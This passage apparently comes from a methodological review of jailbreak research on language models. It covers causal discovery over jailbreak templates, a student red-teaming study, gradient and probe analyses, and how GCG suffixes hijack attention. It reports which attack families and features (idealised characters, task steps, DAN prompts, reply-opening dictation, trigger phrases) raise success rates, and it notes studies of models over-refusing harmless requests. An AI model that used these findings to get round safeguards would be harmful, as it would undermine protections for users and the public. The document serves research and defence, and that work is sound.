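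Safety training can teach a model to associate harmless wording with refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training requests while keeping the harmless details. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 with its refusals largely removed refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After safety training that also included ordinary questions and answers, it refused 71.4%.

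The researchers then reworded the cleaned-up requests in three stages, each further from the training text. The refusal rate fell to 70.6%, 64.3% and finally 45.4%, as one would expect if the model had learned to associate the harmless wording with refusal. But the last stage also removed details such as the filing cabinet, so the requests became more general as well as less similar to the training text. The test covers whole phrases and situations, so it does not measure how much any single word contributed.

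Xue and colleagues also trained the model to answer harmless requests built from the same details. With 248 of these examples, it refused 59.2% of a set of harmless but alarming prompts, compared with 99.9% after training with about 22,000 general examples. Refusals of school maths problems fell even further, from 95.8% with the general examples to 1% with the new ones. Maths problems share little wording with harmful requests, so much of the improvement must have come from correcting a general tendency to refuse. The new examples also weakened some refusals of harmful requests, raising the attack success rate on one set from 1.4% to 8.0%.

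## Finding influential features across many prompts

Removing part of a jailbreak prompt shows what that part does in one template, but that template may be unusual. Researchers can compare many existing prompts to check whether a feature correlates with success across templates, queries and models, and they may notice features that nobody thought to test. However, the prompts' writers chose which features to combine, so a feature that has no effect can look influential if it often appears alongside one that does.

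### How confounding arises

Suppose researchers collect 100 templates, of which 40 give the model an idealised character and 45 contain a rule against refusing.

| | With the rule | Without the rule | All templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 30 templates, 60% success | 10 templates, 20% success | 40 templates, 50% success |
| No character | 15 templates, 60% success | 45 templates, 20% success | 60 templates, 30% success |

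Templates with the character succeed 20 points more often, yet the character makes no difference in either of the first two columns. The whole gap comes from the rule, which is more common in templates with a character. The rule is a confounder, meaning that it affects the outcome and is linked to the feature under study.

Researchers can correct this error by comparing templates within each column, but only if they have labelled the rule. An ablation avoids the error because it keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and FAR.AI largely avoided it by choosing techniques at random.

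### What causal discovery assumes

Causal discovery methods use existing data to work out which variables affect which. They produce a graph of variables connected by arrows, also called edges. An arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B, so changing A would change B even if every other variable in the graph stayed the same. If A affects B only by changing C, A is an indirect cause of B.

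For example, suppose longer templates succeed more often, and adding a character helps only because it makes a template longer. Templates with a character would then succeed more often overall, but no more often than templates of the same length without one. From this pattern, an algorithm could draw arrows from character to length and from length to success, but none directly from character to success.

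The same data would fit a graph in which length affects both of the other variables because long templates have more room for a character. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains that independence tests cannot distinguish such graphs. Many standard algorithms recover only a set of equivalent graphs, even with unlimited data, according to *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026). Researchers therefore add outside knowledge, such as the fact that a reply cannot affect the prompt before it.

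*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists four assumptions behind one major family of these methods:

- The causal Markov condition: once the direct causes of a variable are known, the only other variables that carry information about it are its own effects.
- Faithfulness: when two variables look independent, the structure of the graph explains it. Effects that happen to cancel out break this assumption. If a character weakened refusal but also made the prompt easier to recognise as a jailbreak, it could look irrelevant.
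- Causal sufficiency: no unmeasured variable affects two or more of the measured ones.
- Correct statistical decisions: the tests on the sample give the right answer about which variables are related.

Causal sufficiency is the hardest assumption to defend for jailbreak prompts. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) points out that without it, two related variables may share a hidden cause. For example, experienced writers might use more task steps and also phrase their requests better in ways that no label records. Task steps would then correlate with success even if they had no effect. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) says that real data "inevitably" violate this assumption, because researchers cannot observe everything.

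### Causal Analyst's 35,000 attempts

In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied causal discovery to jailbreak prompts with a system called Causal Analyst. They used 100 templates, some from public sources and some they wrote themselves. They combined each template with 50 harmful queries and sent the 5,000 prompts to seven models, for a total of 35,000 attempts. They tested every template with the same queries on the same models, so an easy query or a weak model cannot explain why one template did better than another.

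The researchers labelled each prompt with 37 features that a person can understand. Of these, 27 describe techniques in three groups: disguising the text, redirecting the model's task or viewpoint, and setting up characters or scenes. The other ten describe properties of the whole prompt, such as its length, tone and number of task steps. The researchers used fixed rules to measure features such as length, and GPT-4o to judge features such as tone.

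A language model then gave each reply one or more of five labels: harmful, warning, refusing, guiding the user towards better conduct, or neutral. Its instructions were to judge harm "from the perspective of Chinese laws and values", with particular attention to politics. One reply labelled harmful was a crude insult about a pop star. A feature that helps produce such a reply may do little to elicit harmful answers to queries about weapons.

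To build the graph, the researchers trained a neural network to learn a weight for every possible arrow, then dropped the arrows with low weights. A mathematical constraint prevented loops. The network's input combined the feature labels with a language model's internal representation of the prompt.

Pan and colleagues also ruled out some arrows in advance. They assumed, for instance, that replies could not affect the techniques in a prompt and that a technique in one group could not cause a technique in another. With 37 features and five reply types, there were 42 × 42 = 1,764 possible arrows. Their assumptions allowed 628, and Causal Analyst kept 213 of those, about a third.

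Two older algorithms found 174 and 381 arrows in the same data. Causal Analyst's 213 arrows include all 174 from the first and are all among the 381 from the second. Pan and colleagues consider their graph the best balance between missing real causes and including false ones. But nobody knows the true graph, so these counts cannot show which algorithm came closest to it.

The total also depends on the cut-off for weak arrows. Pan and colleagues give 0.3 as the default, but the arrows in their worked example have weights between 0.012 and 0.037, so they must have used a lower cut-off or rescaled the weights. They do not explain which they did.

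### What the leading causes have in common

Pan and colleagues highlight an idealised character and the number of task steps as direct causes of harmful answers. The idealised character is surprising, because Yu and colleagues found that describing the model's character as immoral mattered a great deal. Pan and colleagues labelled characters with negative traits separately, but those traits aren't among the leading causes of any type of reply. The studies used different templates and models, which may explain the disagreement.

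The table lists the five leading direct causes of each type of reply. In the paper, "background task" means conditions that a scene implies but does not state.

| Type of reply | Leading direct causes |
|---|---|
| Harmful | Type of disguise, idealised character, background task, task steps, amount of background information |
| Warning | Type of disguise, idealised character, background task, task steps, amount of background information |
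| Refusing | Type of disguise, idealised character, background task, amount of background information, rephrasing of the query |
| Guiding | Scrambled text, idealised character, background task, task steps, presence of a question |
| Neutral | Character-level disguise, rephrasing of the query, demand for an opposite answer, background task, task steps |

The lists for harmful answers and warnings are identical, and four of the same five features appear in the list for refusals. This may not be a mistake, because a harmful answer can include a warning, and a feature that turns refusals into harmful answers affects how often both occur. But the table ranks features by how often they occurred together with each type of reply, so a common feature could rank highly for every type. It doesn't show whether a feature makes a reply more or less likely, or by how much, so a developer couldn't use it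 to tell which features make a model answer and which make it refuse.

Some arrows between features are also hard to believe. Pan and colleagues highlight a path from the richness of a prompt's vocabulary to its amount of background information, and from there to harmful answers. Taken literally, this means that using more varied words would add background information to a prompt. It seems more likely that writers who added background information needed more varied words.

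### Why the shuffling test is not enough

To check the graph, Pan and colleagues shuffled the data so that the replies no longer matched the features of the prompts, then retrained the system. The number of arrows fell from 213 to 78. The two graphs differed by 135 arrows, exactly the size of the drop, so all 78 must also have been in the original graph. They may be arrows between features, which would survive if the researchers shuffled only the replies, but the paper gives no breakdown.

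The test is good evidence that the system responds to real patterns in the data, but it can't show that those patterns are causal, because shuffling also destroys confounded associations. In the invented example with the idealised character, shuffling the replies would remove both the false link between the character and success and the true link between the rule and success.

The 35,000 attempts also contain much less information about templates than 35,000 independent attempts would. A template's use of an idealised character stays the same across queries and models, so evidence about that feature comes from comparing 100 templates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 templates have a feature, 70 do not, and success rates vary between templates with a standard deviation of 20 points. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 9 points. If researchers treated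 all 35,000 attempts as independent, with an overall success rate of 30%, they would get a margin of about 1 point.

The 37 features form 666 pairs, far more than the number of templates. Some pairs probably always occur together, which causes the same problem as with word scores.

Other researchers handled repeated text by giving each prompt its own baseline chance of success in their statistical model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) did this in a study of strings added to the end of harmful requests. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) did it for both prompts and participants. There, a prompt whose baseline was one standard deviation above average had almost seven times the odds of success of an average prompt, even after accounting for the attack strategy, subject and target. Strategy labels such as "role play"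 therefore left out much of what made one prompt more successful than another.

Pan and colleagues describe no such adjustment. They also divided their data into training and test sets by type of reply, not by template, so some templates almost certainly appeared in both sets. A stricter test would keep whole templates out of training and check whether the features still predicted how models replied to them.

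### Changing the features

The strongest evidence for a causal effect in this study comes from an experiment in which Pan and colleagues trained a model to rewrite prompts so that a chosen feature became stronger, then measured how often the new versions produced harmful answers. They used prompts from their own data and from two public sets of harmful queries, TwinBreak and a small version of Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT. The table shows the success rates before and after rewriting.

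| Model | Own data | StrongREJECT | TwinBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 23.7% → 28.0% | 6.7% → 12.8% | 12.0% → 18.7% |
| Baichuan2 | 35.6% → 38.8% | 0% → 12.8% | 11.0% → 26.8% |
| Llama 3 | 14.3% → 15.1% | 1.7% → 3.6% | 1.0% → 1.2% |
| GLM4 | 34.9% → 38.1% | 10.0% → 17.7% | 24.0% → 29.9% |

Success rose in all 12 comparisons, which would be unlikely if rewriting had no effect. But many of the gains are small. Pan and colleagues emphasise relative improvements, such as 115% for Llama 3 on StrongREJECT, which is a rise of only two percentage points. The small StrongREJECT set has 60 queries, so Llama 3's success rate before rewriting corresponds to one successful query.

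The gains on the researchers' own data range from 0.7 to 4.4 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. If the 5,000 test attempts were spread evenly over the seven models, each model had about 700. Comparing two separate samples of that size gives a margin of error of roughly 4 to 5 points. Using the same prompts before and after should narrow that margin, but Llama 3's gain could easily be due to chance.

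The researchers also checked whether the extra length explained the results. The rewritten prompts averaged about 146 tokens, compared with 137 for the originals. Padding the originals to about 144 tokens with meaningless filler raised the jailbreak success rate on Qwen by at most 1 point and slightly lowered it on Llama 3. Length alone therefore probably accounts for little of the 4.4-point gain on Qwen, although meaningless filler may affect a model differently from an ordinary sentence. The earlier removal tests lacked this kind of length control.

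These results show that the rewriting helped, but they don't confirm the graph, because any fluent rewriting that added instructions might have raised success. The researchers did not compare these prompts with ones in which the same model strengthened features that the graph does not list as direct causes. If success had risen less for those prompts, that would have shown that the graph was useful for choosing what to change.

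The table also combines all the rewritten features, so it has no separate result for an idealised character or for the number of task steps. In the paper's example of adding task steps, the rewriting model added an instruction about the wording of the reply, which is an output specification in Feng and colleagues' scheme. The rewrite therefore changed more than the number of task steps.

All seven models in the original data came out between August 2023 and October 2024. Pan and colleagues left GPT-4o out of the rewriting test because of its cost, so the only evidence from an intervention comes from four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Besides using the graph to explain why prompts succeed, they used it to train a tool that extracts the underlying request from a disguised prompt.

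Pooling all the queries can also hide differences between topics, and a graph of averages cannot explain why a particular prompt worked. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the same strategy may work for a request about violence and fail for one about a cyberattack, so researchers should explain individual successes.

### Attacks by 48 students

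*Guarding the Guardrails* used data from people who could change their approach as they went. The researchers asked 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. Each student had a two-hour session, and most wrote in Italian. The nine tasks included eliciting gender or ethnic bias, obtaining harmful information, making the model state falsehoods, and getting it to reveal a secret word or its standing instructions.

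The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers labelled the techniques in each conversation by hand, using a classification of 50 techniques in seven families. They based it on earlier schemes and refined it using the students' attacks.

The table lists the seven families and two other categories. "Ready-made triggers" are strings that other researchers had found by automated search, and "no technique" means the student simply asked.

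| Category | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made triggers | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Misleading the model through earlier context | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Roles and fictional scenes | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Overload and distraction | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Claims of special privileges | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
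| Encoding and disguise | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The conversation counts add up to 2,457 because many attacks used techniques from more than one category. A successful attack that used both a role and persuasion therefore counts as a success for both categories, even if only one of them helped.

Most of the differences between families are too small to rank them. Roles and fictional scenes did 3.2 points better than conflicting goals, but the margin of error is about 3.7 points, assuming the conversations were independent. The true margin is probably wider, because each student contributed many conversations and some branched from the same opening messages.

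The ranking of the seven families has already changed once. The *Guarding the Guardrails* project page quotes the paper's totals, but its rates are based on 1,398 conversations and 195 successes. On that page, persuasion ranks first with 17.1% and misleading context second with 16.9%. A few dozen extra conversations, or changes to some labels, were enough to move persuasion from third place to first.

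Results for single techniques rest on even fewer cases. Attacks that dictated how the reply should begin succeeded 19 times, a rate of 31.1%. Prompts from the DAN family succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations, or 31.8%, but the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 53%. DAN prompts may therefore have been anywhere from slightly more effective than the average attack to almost four times as effective.

A family's average success rate can also hide large differences between its techniques. Encoding and disguise had the lowest rate of the seven families, but one of its techniques, short trigger phrases, succeeded in 12 of the 41 conversations where students used it alone. If the family's total includes those 41, its other 98 conversations produced one success. Developers who looked only at the family's average might overlook trigger phrases.

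### The effect of the task

Students succeeded 48% of the time when the task was to get around an arbitrary restriction in the model's standing instructions, compared with 13.6% overall. This makes the task a confounder. Suppose a technique had no effect and every other task had a success rate of 10%. If a fifth of the technique's uses were on the easier task, its overall success rate would be 17.6%, higher than that of any family in the table.

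The project page gives separate success rates for four tasks with clearly hostile aims: two kinds of harmful information, the secret word and the standing instructions. The rate for encoding and disguise falls from 7.8% on all tasks to 3.2% on these four, and the rate for plain requests falls from 6.1% to 1.9%. The page reports an overall success rate of 19.5% on the four tasks, which is hard to reconcile with its breakdown, where none of the seven families exceeds 14.9%.

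Students also chose their techniques for reasons that could affect the results. Some might have saved an elaborate technique until simpler ones had failed, which would make it look weaker, or copied one that had just worked for a classmate. More skilful students may have preferred certain techniques. Researchers could partly correct for these biases with the statistical method from *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, which gives each participant a separate baseline. Assigning techniques at random would address them more directly.

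Presenting a request as harmless, for example as research or a game, was the only technique that appeared in at least one success on every task, a finding that depends less on these rates. However, students used it in 240 conversations, so it had many more chances than a rare technique to succeed on every task.

### Giving a detector the classification

*Guarding the Guardrails* also tested whether its classification helps a model recognise attacks. The researchers gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. They left out attacks on the secret word, the standing instructions and the arbitrary restriction, because the user's intent was ambiguous in those cases.

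GPT-5 detected 60 of the 91 attacks (65.9%) without the classification and 71 (78.0%) with it, gaining 13 detections and losing two. By the earlier formula for paired comparisons, the improvement is 12 points plus or minus 8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The largest gain, 29.4%, was on attacks meant to make the model state falsehoods.

But every conversation in the test was a successful attack, so a detector that called every message a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The result therefore does not show whether the classification helped GPT-5 tell attacks from ordinary requests. A long list of attack techniques might just have made it more likely to label any message an attack. To find out, the researchers would need to run the same comparison on harmless conversations, including some with role-play or fiction, and count the false alarms.

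The classification may also have had an advantage on these conversations, because the researchers had refined it using attacks from the same event. New attacks by other people would be a fairer test.

A second experiment suggests that GPT-5 may have become more sensitive to attacks without understanding them much better. When asked to name the techniques in each conversation, it found on average 22% of the correct families without the classification and 26% with it. For more specific techniques, the share rose from 14% to 20%. Even with the full list, GPT-5 missed about three-quarters of the families that people had identified, so a security team could not rely on its labels to learn which techniques attackers were using.

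## Tracing influence inside the model

Statistics over many prompts can link a feature of the prompt to success, but they don't show what that feature does inside the model. If a model's weights are public, researchers can record the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, then change some of them and see whether the reply changes. They cannot do this with models available only through a chat window or an API, so most of the evidence comes from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

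### Activations, attention and probes

A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. It passes these lists through a few dozen layers, each of which updates every list. The updated lists are called activations. Within a layer, the attention step brings information from earlier tokens into later ones, while the rest of the layer works on each token separately.

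The activations at the last token before the reply determine how the reply begins. In chat models, this token is the same whatever the user wrote, because a few fixed markers separate the user's message from the reply. Any difference between two prompts' activations there must have come from earlier tokens through attention, which makes this token a convenient place to compare prompts.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict something, such as whether a jailbreak will succeed. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. For example, researchers could probably train a probe to detect whether the harbour prompt mentions a wet evening, even if the weather has no effect on the model's answer about bowlines.

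Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the reply changes. Suppose the model answers as Marta when the prompt describes her and in a neutral voice when it doesn't. If copying the last few tokens' activations from the Marta run into the neutral run makes the model answer as Marta, those activations carried the role. In a related test, attention knockout, researchers stop one group of tokens from passing information to another.

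### Scoring words with gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. To score the tokens of a prompt x, researchers choose an output y and calculate

influence of token i = ‖ ∂ log P(y | x) / ∂eᵢ ‖

P(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y after the prompt x, eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and the double bars give the length of the resulting vector. One backward pass through the model scores every token, whereas ablation needs a new run for each deletion.

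Token Highlighter, a defence that Hu and colleagues published in 2025, uses an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here's" as y. This choice is based on the assumption that successful jailbreak prompts make a model begin its reply by agreeing (*Computational Safety for Generative AI*, 2025). The defence weakens the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens before the model answers. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) uses the same score to find answers that an attacker has planted in documents.

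Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, used gradients to examine a detector they had built. The detector puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the user's prompt and flags the prompt if the model's confidence in the first token of its reply is low. The researchers wanted to know how much this instruction influenced the reply. With m tokens in the instruction and q in the user's prompt, they calculated its contribution to the first k tokens of the reply as

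contribution = (1/k) × sum over n of [instruction's scores for reply token n / all input scores for reply token n] × √((m + q)/m)

On Vicuna 7B, the instruction contributed more to the reply's first token in ordinary prompts than in jailbreak prompts. The difference was smaller over the first five or ten tokens of the reply. Chen and colleagues conclude that jailbreak prompts draw the model's attention away from the instruction.

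Prompt length could explain part of this difference. The square root is meant to correct for the instruction being a smaller share of a longer input, but it does so only partly. If every input token has the same score and the instruction has 6 tokens, then with a 54-token prompt the instruction has 10% of the total score and its contribution is 0.1 × √10, or 0.32. With a 594-token prompt, its share is 1% and its contribution is 0.01 × √100, or 0.10. If the jailbreak prompts were longer than the ordinary ones, the instruction would therefore appear to contribute less, even if the jailbreak prompts drew no special attention.

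Adding and removing the instruction gives more direct evidence. The researchers did this on the same model with prompts from AutoDAN, a program that generates readable jailbreak prompts. They measured how often a random jailbreak prompt would produce a less confident first token than a random ordinary prompt. Adding the instruction raised this figure from 16% to 79%, so the instruction clearly affected the two kinds of prompt differently, but this doesn't show that attention was the reason. Without the instruction, these jailbreak prompts usually produced more confident first tokens than ordinary prompts, the opposite of the pattern that inspired the detector.

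### Why deleting a high-scoring word may change nothing

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a word's embedding, but deleting the word is a large change. Suppose a word's strength s ranges from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and the model's tendency to agree is 4s(1 − s). At full strength the slope is −4, so the word gets a high influence score. Yet deleting the word has no effect, because the tendency to agree is zero at both s = 1 and s = 0.

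The influence score can also be too low. If the tendency to agree rises until the word reaches half strength and then levels off, the slope at full strength is zero, so the word gets a score of zero even though deleting it would remove the whole effect.

The score also has no sign, because the length of a gradient is never negative. A word that makes agreement less likely can therefore score as highly as one that makes it more likely. For example, an alarming word in the query might rank first because it makes refusal more likely, and deleting it would then help the attacker.

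An agreeable opening also doesn't always mean that a jailbreak succeeded. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) has a separate category for failed attacks in which the model first promised to help and then refused. A word could therefore strongly influence the promise without affecting whether the model gives a harmful answer.

Some prompts may have no small group of decisive words. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) calls a jailbreak prompt "semantic" if it is fluent and can't be neutralised by removing any short run of tokens, because the attack lies in the meaning of the whole prompt. A list of the highest-scoring words would be of little use for such a prompt. The definition doesn't show how many prompts fit it, though, and some long prompts rely heavily on one kind of statement. The one that Yu and colleagues took apart lost almost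 half its success when they removed the statements about the character's immorality.

Gradient scores are therefore best used to choose which words to test by removal or replacement. This can save a lot of time on a long prompt, but low-scoring words need some testing too, since a word with a score near zero can still have a large effect.

### Predicting success before the model replies

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They rewrote 300 harmful requests in 35 attack styles and kept the plain version of each, for a total of 10,800 prompts. They gave every prompt to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used an automated judge to label the replies.

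For each model, the researchers selected equal numbers of successful and failed attempts and trained the probes on 80% of them. The probes used only activations from the last token of the prompt, averaged over the model's layers, so they made their predictions before the model had written anything. The simplest was a linear probe, which calculates

predicted chance of success = sigmoid(w · x + b)

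Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The other two were small neural networks, which can also learn non-linear patterns, such as a feature that matters only when another is present.

For each of the ten most successful attack styles, the researchers then retrained the probes without that style and tested them on it. The table gives the range of results across the three types of probe.

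| Model | Accuracy on known styles | Mean accuracy on styles left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79–81% | 41–51% |

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attack styles work through different internal features. They add that a universal feature could still exist in a form their probes can't detect.

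Accuracy may also drop because a probe learns to recognise each attack style and how often it works. On Ministral, the median style succeeded on 26% of requests and the best on more than 90%, so a probe could predict success fairly well this way. But those success rates would not help it with a new style, even if all the styles weakened refusal in the same way. Researchers could check this explanation by testing whether a probe can distinguish successes from failures within a single style.

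The low accuracy on new styles may also come partly from training the probes on equal numbers of successes and failures, which tends to make a probe predict too many successes for a style that rarely works. On Llama 3.2, no style succeeded on more than 14% of requests, so always predicting failure would have been at least 86% accurate, while the probes averaged 64% at best. The probes might still have ranked the attempts in roughly the right order, with too low a threshold for predicting success, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether they did or whether they learned nothing useful.

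To test whether the features they had found affect behaviour, the researchers shifted each model's activations towards values that a probe associated with success or failure, then gave the models 100 plain harmful requests. Without any shift, the models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average. When one of the non-linear probes guided the shift, compliance rose to 41.0% for shifts towards success and fell to 4.8% for shifts towards failure. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so the shifts had not simply damaged the models.

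The linear probe produced much smaller changes, to 27.8% and 15.2%, although it predicted success about as well as the non-linear probes. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a feature affects behaviour. The shifts are good evidence that the features can influence compliance. But the test used requests without jailbreak text, so it doesn't show that jailbreak prompts succeed by changing the same features.

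### Copying activations from successful attacks

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied a narrower kind of attack, GCG, in more depth. GCG automatically searches for a suffix, usually gibberish, that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The researchers generated 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes also worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

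The researchers first used attention knockout on 1,000 successful attacks. When they stopped the suffix from passing information to the fixed markers just before the reply, the attacks almost always failed. Blocking the suffix's influence on other parts of the text, including the opening of the reply, only occasionally made them fail.

The suffix must do more than get the model to start with the kind of agreeable opening that Wei and colleagues studied and then continue in the same spirit, because the knockout still worked when the researchers supplied such an opening themselves. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed.

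The patching experiment used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one success and one failure on the same request. The researchers copied the attention outputs at the fixed markers from the successful run into the failed one, leaving the failed prompt unchanged. In most pairs, the failed attack then succeeded. The success rate rose slightly when they also copied values from the first few tokens of the reply.

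The knockout experiment shows that these attacks need the information that passes from the suffix to the markers. The patching experiment shows that the information that reaches the markers is usually enough to turn a failed attack into a successful one. Patching didn't work in every pair, so other parts of the computation must sometimes matter. The copied values also included information from the request, but both runs used the same request, so this probably doesn't explain the change.

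### How strongly a suffix dominates the prompt

To measure how much each part of a prompt contributes at the last marker, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. Attention adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens. If a is the total and c is the sum of the contributions from one part of the prompt, then

dominance = (c · a) / (a · a)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the rest of the prompt contributes (1, −1), so the total is (4, 0). The suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75, and the rest of the prompt has a dominance of 4/16, or 0.25. The scores for all parts add up to 1. Attention weights alone would be less informative, because a token can have a large weight but contribute a very small vector.

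The researchers compared six kinds of suffix, including random text, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak instruction, on 30 harmful requests. GCG suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times as high as those of the other kinds. In successful GCG attacks, the harmful request contributed very little.

Across 350 suffixes, those that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance (rank correlation 0.55, 95% interval 0.47 to 0.62). The researchers chose which layer to measure using ten requests and tested the relationship on 20 others, which reduces the risk of picking a layer that looked good by chance. The pattern also held among attempts that the model refused, so high dominance isn't simply a by-product of success.

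Dampening the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. This suggests that dominance helps the attacks succeed, and that it does so in more than one model.

These results may not apply to ordinary jailbreak prompts. A GCG suffix is a short string with no readable content, while a role-play template may be several paragraphs long with the query in the middle. The hand-written instruction in the comparison had lower dominance, but the paper elsewhere describes hand-written jailbreaks as strongly dominant, so the two types may differ only in degree.

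### Rerouted pathways

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried to map the computation inside Llama 2 7B. They trained additional networks to break down the model's activations into thousands of separate features. For each prompt, they drew a graph whose nodes are active features and whose links show how strongly one feature affects another. They compared the graphs for 30 pairs of prompts, each made up of a harmless prompt and an attack.

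Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. The researchers tested whether success correlated with any of four measures:

| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with success | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph deviation | Share of features without a match in the other graph | 0.210 | 0.010 to 0.483 | 0.264 |
| Safety suppression | Number of features much weaker under attack | −0.127 | −0.227 to −0.003 | 0.503 |
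| Attack emergence | Number of features active only under attack | 0.163 | −0.070 to 0.605 | 0.389 |
| Path rerouting | Change in the strength of the main pathways | 0.461 | 0.189 to 0.722 | 0.010 |

Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route computation around safety features instead of switching them off. The evidence for this is weak. They tested four measures, which makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. The usual correction multiplies the p-value by four, which gives 0.04, still just below the customary threshold of 0.05. They also write that only the interval for path rerouting excludes zero, but in their table the intervals for graph deviation and safety suppression exclude it too.

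A bigger problem is that only four attacks succeeded. One of the four replies began by describing the model as responsible and ethical, but the researchers counted it as a success because longer versions went on to give technical content. That attack had the highest rerouting score of the four, 1.49. If a stricter judge had called it a failure, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.32 and the p-value would have risen to about 0.09, before any correction for testing four measures.

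Despite its name, the "path rerouting" score also doesn't distinguish between the computation taking another route and the original pathway just becoming weaker. The researchers multiplied the strengths of the links along each of the 20 strongest pathways in the harmless prompt's graph, then calculated how much each product changed under attack. If a pathway has two links with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4, its product is 0.2. If an attack halves the second link, the product falls to 0.1, a change of 50%.

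The safety suppression measure has a more basic fault. It counts features that were active for the harmless prompt and became much weaker under attack. But a question about cooking should not activate features that produce refusals, so the measure would miss them if a jailbreak suppressed them. A better baseline would be the same harmful request without the jailbreak. The graphs also covered only the early layers, although the researchers' analysis suggests that safety-related processing continues in later ones. The lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether jailbreaks suppress safety features.

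Most of the signal came from attacks that lead from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a linking idea. Among 11 such prompts, the four successes scored 0.88 or more and the seven failures 0.67 or less. However, the researchers moved one of the successes into this group after their keyword rules had put it elsewhere. The published mean and standard deviation also imply that at least one refused prompt outside the group scored above 0.88, so the separation doesn't hold for all 30 prompts. The model refused all 16 attacks that used personas, special modes, hypothetical framing or direct orders to ignore instructions, so the study can't show how those techniques work when they succeed.

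A further test on 500 pairs was inconclusive. These pairs joined unrelated topics, so their graphs shared almost no features, and the rerouting score was zero for every pair, including the 42 whose attacks succeeded. The researchers rightly treat this as a limit of their measure and not as evidence against rerouting, but the main result remains unreplicated.

The researchers also tried to restore refusals in the four successful attacks by switching off the three features that had emerged most strongly in each. All four attacks still succeeded. The researchers suggest that the effect is spread over many features that can compensate for one another. But the three features accounted for only about 15% of the emerged activation, and a strongly activated feature doesn't necessarily affect the reply. The result contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that targeted interventions improved robustness.

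### One mechanism or several?

Earlier research suggested a simpler explanation, that jailbreaks may succeed because the model no longer represents the request as something to refuse. Ben-Tov and colleagues cite three 2024 studies, including one by Ball and colleagues, that found jailbreak prompts shift a model's activations away from a direction associated with harmfulness. Researchers can find such a direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The position of a new prompt's activations along that direction gives a rough measure of how strongly the model represents the prompt as harmful.

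The dominance results suggest one way this could happen. If most of the information at the last marker comes from the suffix and very little from the harmful request, the activations there should look less like those for a harmful request. Hijacked attention and a lower harmfulness measure would then reflect the same process.

The 2026 graph study by Wagle and colleagues doesn't refute this account, because its suppression measure used harmless prompts as the baseline. Its two-dimensional plot of activations is harder to reconcile with the account, because by layer 15 successful jailbreaks lay among the harmful requests instead of moving away from them. But such a plot keeps only the two directions in which activations vary most, and those could reflect topic or writing style. A jailbreak prompt could therefore sit close to harmful requests on the plot and still score low on the harmfulness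 measure.

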